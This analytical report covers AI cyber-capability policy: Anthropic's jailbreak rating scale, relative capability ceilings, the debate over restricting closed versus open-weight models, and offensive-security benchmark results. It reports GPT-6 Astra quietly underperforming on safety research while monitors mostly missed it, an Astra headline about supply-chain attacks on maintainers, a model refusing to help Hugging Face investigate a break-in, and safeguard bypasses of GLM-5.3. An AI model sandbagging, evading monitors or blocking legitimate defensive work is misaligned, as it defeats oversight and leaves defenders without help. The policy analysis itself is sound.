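Assessors add the four scores to get a level from 0 ("Informational") to 4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. They can't lower that level, but they can raise it if they think the calculation underestimates the danger, for instance because a narrow jailbreak has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software.

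Capability gain counts for more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. A jailbreak that is widely available online, works on every target and takes no skill would score highly on three axes, but it would still get the lowest rating if it yielded only what a free scanner would report.

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows the effect. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the flaw gets a zero in the version set in the present and a more severe rating in the two set in December 2021, though the model does essentially the same thing each time.

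### A ceiling that rises with other models

The scale is for rating jailbreaks after someone has found them, but Anthropic uses the same comparison to decide what Fable 5 should do. It aims to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. If many such models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix it too. Its classifiers still block a large share of these less risky requests, because Anthropic leaves a safety margin to avoid missing dangerous ones.

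This ceiling is relative, and it will rise as other models improve. Suppose Fable can find 60 of the browser's hundred flaws and other widely available models can find 30. Anthropic would allow Fable to reveal those 30 and try to block the rest. A year later, the other models can find 60 and Fable's successor can find 90. Anthropic would still withhold 30 flaws, but it would now allow 60, including some that were off limits a year before. If the other models caught up completely, Anthropic would have no reason under this rule to withhold any. The restrictions can therefore level off or loosen even if models never stop improving.

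The rule covers only finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocks its models from automatically generating exploits regardless of what other models can do. It also expects to keep blocking other risky but sometimes legitimate work, such as penetration testing, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. In addition, it aims to stop its models from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. This limit is closer to an absolute ceiling because it depends on what human experts can do rather than on what rival models can do. The two standards will conflict once widely available models can find such flaws, and Anthropic does not explain which would take precedence.

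### How the permitted level can climb

A relative ceiling protects the public only if somebody is judging whether the general level is safe. If every developer allowed whatever the others already offered, the level would stay the same as long as they all matched each other exactly. But if one developer ignored the rule and released a more capable model without safeguards, the others could treat its abilities as part of what attackers already have and raise their own ceilings.

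The permitted level can also rise by mistake. Suppose two careful developers take turns releasing models, each trying only to match the other's latest model but overestimating its capability by 5%. After ten releases, the permitted level is 63% higher, even though each developer could sincerely report that its latest model added nothing to what attackers already had. Google's capability thresholds avoid this problem because their baseline is fixed, but its release decisions do not.

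How fast the level rises depends partly on what "widely available" means. Anthropic variously refers to flaws that "other widely available models" cannot find, that "no other model" can find, and that "many" models can find. If one rival model is enough to raise the level, the least careful developer sets it for everyone. If it takes many, the level rises more slowly, and defenders have longer to fix the flaws that the first model can find.

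Supporters of a relative ceiling can answer that withholding help attackers can get elsewhere mostly hurts defenders. That is a good reason for any one company to follow the rule, but it does not make the resulting level safe. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell now scores zero because the score measures only what the jailbreak adds, yet anyone who never patched the vulnerability is as exposed to it as in December 2021.

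The draft scale is only a partial remedy. Assessors can raise a rating that seems too low, but it is unclear whether they can do so once a capability gain of zero has ended the scoring. Anthropic's ban on generating exploits is a firmer check, because it would apply even if every rival allowed exploit generation.

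## The case that withholding cyber capability makes the world less secure

Many security practitioners think AI developers should offer strong cyber capability to nearly everyone and watch for abuse. They point out that restrictions on a closed model, which is available only through its developer's service, limit the customers who follow the rules. Attackers can run open-weight models that nobody monitors. If those models are nearly as good, the restrictions weaken defenders and do little to stop attackers.

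### What the practitioners want

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argued that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more of the chips that run AI models, and control the software under attack. The maker of a mail server can therefore have a model search the code and add a missing length check before any attacker sees the program. Saxe also expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation with traditional methods.

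That last point has little bearing on unskilled attackers, who may gain the most from a model that does the skilled work for them. Saxe concedes that the outcome depends on who adopts AI, how fast they adopt it and how they use it.

Saxe proposes making the best closed models widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He thinks serious attackers will mostly avoid a service where a dedicated team is watching them. But he also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, which nobody can monitor. He accepts that attackers would benefit, but considers it more dangerous for democracies to run their computer systems on models that China controls. A reader could accept the case for monitored access without accepting this argument about China.

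In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an export control directive. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the directive. According to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, they called such models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They wrote that the jailbreak that had alarmed the government only enabled secure code review, and that people could get similar help from GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, or from Kimi 2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. They argued that programmers and security teams need AI to fix flaws in new code and decades of old code before adversaries find them.

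Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter and that nearly 150 people had signed it by 16 June. Stamos said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research".

### Defenders who switch to open-weight models

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's threat research group Talos, described how refusals hinder security teams. When an analyst asks a model to untangle deliberately scrambled malware or explain a working exploit, the model may treat the request as harmful and refuse. The analyst then has to do the work by hand, possibly while an attacker is still inside the network.

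Bianco's main example is the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, asked its usual cloud model to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, delayed the company's response. The safeguard clearly obstructed a victim, but this is a single case. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could have done so during a crisis. He advises organisations to track how often their models refuse and to keep an alternative ready.

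A few months earlier, Bianco would have said the refusals were worth tolerating because the models reasoned so much better than the free ones. He now believes open-weight models have closed most of that gap, so defenders accept the restrictions without getting a better tool.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups measured the gap in 2026, mostly by finding which older closed model performs about as well as the best open-weight one.

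*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated company networks. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

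The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pooled results from several benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Lyptus Research measured the length of tasks that models can complete, in human working time, as described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI, a research group, combines cyber benchmarks into one index, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the index's October scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general ability, not cyber skill.

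| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Pooled cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of cyber task | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

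The 90-day estimate quoted during the cryptography episode is close to Raschka's figure for general ability, but every estimate for cyber tasks is longer. AISI found that the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by the time GLM-5.2 came out in June.

Epoch and AISI measured the gap differently, so Epoch's figure does not necessarily show that it later widened again. AISI counted the months between two release dates, while Epoch counted back from October. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, only four to five months after those models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai initially gave access only to selected security partners, so the public waited longer. Mantell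 and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

The lag between models varies widely by skill. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, beating both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Z.ai tested the public versions of those two models, safeguards may have lowered their scores. Even so, the gap in finding flaws seems small.

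The gap is wider for building exploits and carrying out a whole attack. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 built the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 on average. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so an attacker willing to pay for repeated attempts might do nearly as well with it as with the American models. But the range had no defenders to notice the failed attempts.

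GLM-5.3 soon narrowed that gap too. The Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result for any openly available model.

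These results support the signatories' claim about code review better than their broader claim that Anthropic's models are not uniquely good. When CAISI scored models on building browser exploits, Mythos Preview got 57%, GPT-5.5 got 41% and GLM-5.2 got 21%. On capture-the-flag problems, though, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview 71% to 66%. An attacker could therefore get much of the same help elsewhere in mid-2026, but would have had to wait several months for the most dangerous part.

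### What attackers have done with AI

If attackers mostly use AI for simple jobs, getting the best model a few months late may hardly affect them. Saxe summarises threat-intelligence reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as showing that AI has mostly improved existing tactics, especially reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and deceiving people. Sanabria (2026) reached a similar view in September in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, a newsletter for defenders. Attackers were using AI to polish phishing messages, clone websites and run parts of some attacks, but Sanabria had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. His best guess was that flaws known for years still worked well enough.

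This weakens the case for restrictions, since it suggests that the feared attacks are not yet common. It also weakens the claim that restrictions greatly harm defenders. Saxe lists the weaknesses behind most breaches, all of which an organisation can fix without Mythos: administrator pages exposed to the internet, logins that need only a password, outdated software with known flaws, and accounts with too many privileges.

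Some attackers have gone further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work, and an August 2026 attack by suspected Chinese groups on several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that wants the United States to speed up its use of AI for attack and defence, so it has reason to stress such cases. The attackers in the 2025 campaign used Claude, contrary to Saxe's expectation that serious attackers will avoid closed models. But Anthropic discovered the campaign on its own service and banned the accounts, much as Saxe would want.

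The release of GLM-5.3 is a rough test of what happens when everyone can get such capability. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos openly in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had visibly changed in the month since its release. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. The disclosures can't settle the matter, because we would also expect them if defenders were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever.

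### What a few months can buy

Defenders of restrictions accept that other models will catch up but argue that the delay is valuable. AISI calls it "preparation time", in which people with the best closed models can act before attackers get similar ones. The main example, from Fasano and colleagues, is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared.

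A well-staffed team can fix many bugs in that time. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

The value of a lead also depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate throughout a lead of *L* months and publish each fix at once, and half of the machines still exposed install it every *h* months. When the lead ends, the average share of machines still exposed to each flaw is:

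share exposed = *h* / (*L* × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*L*/*h*))

If half the remaining machines install each fix every month, a six-month lead leaves about 24% exposed and a three-month lead leaves about 42%. If it takes six months for half of them to install it, even a six-month lead leaves 72% exposed. A few extra months therefore help quick patchers a lot, and much more than they help slow ones. The pseudonymous blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thought the industry could now find and fix its vulnerabilities in the time remaining, but that deploying the fixes would be the hard part.

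Anyone slow to install patches is also in more danger now that AI can use a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for eight of them without human help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without seeing the source code.

By November an open-weight model could do something similar. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on six versions of Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. The resulting web page could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who visited it with one of those versions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the same approach failed against Chrome, though they thought a stronger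 model or better prompting might change that.

Equal access to a model may not benefit attackers and defenders equally. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one exposed machine, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a fix, and install it on every machine. Checking code before release, Saxe's strongest example, avoids most of those steps but doesn't protect programs already in use. If a hospital cannot install updates for months, giving everyone the same model may help its attackers before it helps the hospital.

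### Whether banning abusers works

The other advantage of a closed model is that its developer can watch how people use it and ban those who misuse it. An open-weight model has little protection beyond its refusal training.

That training can be weak even before anyone removes it. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but CAISI found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that lacked an obviously criminal purpose.

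Bianco objects that after developers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they run themselves. If so, a ban still sets them back several months, but the delay shrinks as the gap between open and closed models narrows. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) considered it already too late in June to keep powerful capability from attackers. He found the same assumption behind a warning that month from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

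Saxe also wants monitoring and bans, so his disagreement with the developers is about when to intervene. If a developer acts only after it detects abuse, defenders face fewer refusals, but an attacker who has already obtained a working exploit can keep it. Blocking the request prevents this, but it also stops defenders who ask for the same thing. A quick ban could work nearly as well as blocking against long attacks that need the model at every step, but it would come too late to stop an attacker who needs only a single exploit against widely used software.

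The head-start argument also supports giving defenders more access than they have now. A lead helps most if everyone who maintains important software can use the better model before the lead ends. Vetting only large organisations for access would exclude the small teams that maintain much of the software others depend on.

### Observations that would favour each side

The practitioners' case would look stronger if zero-day attacks stayed rare for a year after GLM-5.3's release, or if investigators found that banned groups quickly resumed the same attacks with open-weight models. It would also look stronger if the lag in building exploits shrank to a few weeks, because a restriction would then give defenders almost no extra time. Wider access would carry less risk if organisations used AI to install fixes within days.

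The evidence would favour restrictions if it showed that attackers give up or become less effective after a ban, that the lag stays near six months or grows, and that fixes still take months to reach most machines.

The most informative study would compare software whose makers had early access to Mythos Preview with similar software whose makers did not. If attackers with GLM-5.3 break into the second group far more often, early access worked. The same result would also support the signatories' complaint, because that software's makers were defenders who had to wait.

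## Whether measured cyber capability is levelling off

Under a fixed safety limit, restrictions keep growing only if new models keep getting better at attacking computer systems. Tests of cyber capability are the most direct evidence of whether they do. These tests would show a convincing plateau if several successive models, from more than one developer, scored about the same on a test that still contained tasks a better model could solve. The testers would also have to give every model the same computing budget and switch off its safeguards, because otherwise a flat score might only reflect a small budget or frequent refusals.

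### Exploiting known flaws

Tests are easiest to mark when they use flaws that people have already found. CyberGym has 1,507 of them, all from real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program but not its patched version, which shows that the model triggered the right flaw. In the mail-server example, a long enough attachment name might crash the server, but an attacker would have to do much more to take control of the machine.

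The best scores on CyberGym have barely moved. Mythos Preview scored 83% in April 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* later reported scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work. These flat scores may reflect the limits of the test rather than a plateau in capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the benchmark is essentially saturated, meaning that models already score about as high as anyone can. About 5% of the benchmark's descriptions of flaws are too vague to identify the flaw. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. When any crash counts, the strongest models succeed at least 95% of the time. Because a saturated test cannot separate the top models, GLM-5.3's score of 84.5% is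 weak evidence that it had caught up with closed models.

ExploitGym is harder because the model has to write an exploit. It is given a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to find a way to run arbitrary code, which it proves by reading a secret piece of text. The benchmark has 898 flaws from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and ordinary programs. In the first published results, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

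In November, OpenAI announced that *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version of Astra tuned for security work and available only to approved customers, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an exploit of this kind, so a perfect model would score about 65%. If that also holds for OpenAI's version of the test, GPT-6 Cyber already solves about three quarters of the solvable tasks. Another gain of 16 points would take its successor to the maximum, and scores would then level off even if the underlying ability kept improving.

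ExploitGym scores published in different months can also suggest a decline that did not happen. Earlier in the year, Neowin reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, while OpenAI now gives 32.1% for its successor. Yet OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) found that the successor performed better on this benchmark. For that comparison, OpenAI rebuilt the test in more secure environments with strict monitoring, which probably lowered the scores.

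ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, all in V8, but it leaves more of the browser's defences switched on and gives the model less information about the flaw. Models get partial credit for each of 16 capabilities they gain on the way to running code of their choice. In July the strongest closed models had fully exploited only about half of 41 flaws in the same engine. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that Astra then got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which later models can at best equal.

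### Finding new flaws and exploiting them

An attacker who wants a zero-day has no description of the flaw to start from. Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3, built a benchmark for this situation called *FrontierCyber*. Irregular describes the targets as real phones, databases, networks and hosted services with their normal defences. Nobody plants flaws in them or tells the model where to look.

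Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 of these challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Irregular also ran a set of 22 short tasks and CyScenarioBench, in which a model must carry out a long, multi-stage attack.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
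| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it predicted they would be. Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. But Astra did better than Sol at all three levels where either model solved anything, and its successful runs cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token.

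In one case, Astra found a memory flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and wrote a remote exploit for it, which requires only a network connection to the target. The exploit ran code with the server's own privileges. Astra was not the first OpenAI model to manage this, as OpenAI had credited GPT-5.6-Cyber with a remote attack on a popular database in August. Single finds show that a model can do something, but not how often it succeeds or how fast it is improving.

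OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the company's much larger search of the Linux kernel, in which scout and analyst agents looked for flaws, and later stages confirmed them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them, and wrote patches. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). With the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. Kovacs (2026) calculated in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that GPT-6 Cyber's run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per exploited flaw. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws.

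The nearly sixfold difference probably exaggerates how much ability grew from one generation to the next, because GPT-6 Cyber has extra security training and Sol does not. Sol also declines most advanced security requests even when OpenAI removes the outer safeguards. If it refused to write some of the kernel exploits, 166 understates what it could do. ExploitGym offers a fairer comparison because both models are security-trained, and the score rose by about half. In August OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws of this type in the kernel of an unnamed operating system. If that was Linux, the two security-trained models may differ by a factor of about two.

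GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known ones were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla had fixed the 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview seven months earlier. Unless all 81 were added after that, Mythos Preview's spring search had left serious flaws behind. It is hard to say whether fewer flaws remain after each search, because two companies ran the searches with different models and, presumably, different budgets.

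### Attacking whole networks

Progress was steady at first on "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated networks (cyber ranges). With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. With a larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

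In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed this seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

The designers of those two ranges built in a chain of vulnerabilities, so a route to the goal certainly existed. AISI's next range, "Zero Energy", had no deliberate route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026), specialists worked on it for five months with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI expected it to hold for some time.

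GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test range on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, so the range was somewhat easier than AISI intended.

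A model's success rate on a long attack could go from zero to 100% in one generation without an enormous leap in capability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and ends if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attacks, while one that completes each step 99% of the time will finish about 82%. Real models can often recover from a failed step, so the arithmetic is only illustrative, but it explains why scores on long attacks can stay near zero for a while and then rise sharply.

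CyScenarioBench is better for comparing models across companies, because Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the scores reported by different developers are comparable. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% in April and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. Astra scored 59% and left some tasks unsolved.

### How long a task models can complete

Another approach is to measure how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take an expert two hours, and does worse on longer ones, its 80% time horizon is two hours.

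In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but leaves open whether they belong to a new one. Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time of about six months, between AISI's two figures.

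These estimates are becoming less precise as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explained that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were starting to exceed what AISI's tasks could measure. Once a model completes nearly every task, its horizon must be longer than the tests can measure, so the testers have to extrapolate. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, a quarter of the smaller budget on "The Last Ones", so the measured horizons are probably shorter than the models could reach with more tokens.

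### Signs of slowing

The clearest sign of slower progress is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June. It put the model far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development but "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview".

However, the two Mythos models were only two months apart, and the first was an unusually large advance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Even if Anthropic had made no further progress by June, its best model would still have been about 5 months ahead of that trend. A modest gain after Mythos Preview is therefore consistent with the old rate of improvement. The next version, Mythos 5.1, matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal tests, which is consistent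 with anything from no progress to steady progress.

OpenAI's models went through a similar pause, which could reasonably have been taken for a plateau. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe flaws Sol found, and that each success cost about the same or slightly more with Sol. It concludes that Sol had not reached a new threshold. The next model, Astra, solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol.

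The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are different. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools before they got results from Mythos Preview. The model found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. This may well be the kind of limit a browser reaches once a model has found all its flaws. But it would apply to one exceptionally well-checked program, and Mythos Preview could still be much better than its predecessors at attacking others.

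### Why scores can go flat while models improve

CyberGym is now too easy for the best models. Anthropic later wrote that when it introduced Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture the model's abilities. It worked with the creators of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which were hard enough, but Astra reached the top of ExploitBench within months. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the same problem had led testers and the US government to rethink how they measure these models.

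Scores can also look flat because a test is too hard at first. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions. Through late 2024, most models scored below 25% on it, and the results looked fairly flat. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a top score of 82% by November 2025. The 2024 results met one of the conditions for a convincing plateau, because there was plenty of room for higher scores, yet progress resumed within a year.

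A model with a larger token budget can try more approaches. On AISI's two older ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A tester who set a small budget could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit. The budget can also affect how models compare. On ExploitBench, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber when both had 300 turns, but that the gap narrowed at 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security-trained model, tends to reason at greater length, so a tight limit probably hurts it more.

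A model may also hold back during tests. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. If Astra did the same in cyber tests, its scores understate its ability, and a flat result from a later model would be weaker evidence that capability is levelling off.

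### Why harm can lag behind scores

Testers often remove obstacles that a real attacker would face. ExploitGym normally runs with standard defences switched off. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra took control of a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had disabled the sandbox that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox in an ordinary browser. Radar Digital likewise warns that GPT-6 Cyber's success rate on ExploitGym is not its success rate against whatever system an attacker might choose.

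The 948 Linux exploits have a different limitation. They work only for an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, for example by using a stolen password. They then give that attacker administrator control, which is called local privilege escalation. The exploits would be very useful at that point, but only until the owner installed the patches.

AISI's ranges also have no defenders, so a model faces no penalty for actions that defenders could detect. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported in the spring that AISI was building ranges with active defences, but Zero Energy still had no one monitoring it. AISI also switched off the cyber safeguards that the public version of the model has.

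A higher success rate against real targets would raise the total harm only if attackers used the ability. Many attackers still succeed with old flaws and deceptive emails, and defenders can use the same models to fix their software. But a run that costs $50 removes one reason for attackers not to try. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by calling on organisations to reassess their resilience.

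### Where a limit could still lie

None of these measurements shows that cyber capability has a limit, and Astra's gains over Sol are hard to reconcile with a general limit at or below Astra's level. Rising scores don't rule out a limit above today's best models, since scores would also rise as models approached it.

Two of Irregular's results stayed flat despite room for improvement. Neither Sol nor Astra solved an Elite challenge on FrontierCyber, and their evasion scores were almost identical. The Elite result may resemble Cybench in 2024, when the tasks were too hard for the models of the time. It also fits Irregular's finding that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. The evasion result is more interesting because both models could already do about half of the work. If evading detection is a different skill from finding flaws, it might improve more slowly and limit the models'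 ability to carry out whole attacks. But Irregular had only 22 short tasks across all three categories and compared only two models, both from OpenAI, so this result is weak evidence.

There is even less evidence on whether models are levelling off at finding flaws in source code, the skill that defenders most want. In June, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for this skill that the best models had not saturated. Epoch did find that 21 large organisations had recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than in a typical month of 2025. Some of that increase may have come from people searching harder with abilities that models already had. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and the security start-up AISLE found that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. FrontierCyber has since shown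 that Astra finds flaws that Sol missed, but it measures finding and exploiting together, so its results cannot show whether models are levelling off at finding flaws while still improving at exploiting them.

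## What Anthropic has restricted, release by release

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic first withheld its strongest model from the public, then sold a restricted version nine weeks later. It loosened the restrictions on several later models before it stopped releasing new ones. A developer with a fixed limit on what it offers the public would instead have withheld more with every release, because cyber capability has kept rising.

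| Release or event | What the public got | What vetted users got | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Nothing | The model, for about 50 organisations | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Tighter |
| Opus 4.7, mid-April | The model, with risky cyber work blocked | Fewer blocks | A trial of new safeguards | Tighter than Opus 4.6 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Fable 5, with a weaker model answering flagged requests | Mythos 5 | Anthropic judged its safeguards ready | Looser than Mythos Preview, tighter than Opus 4.8 |
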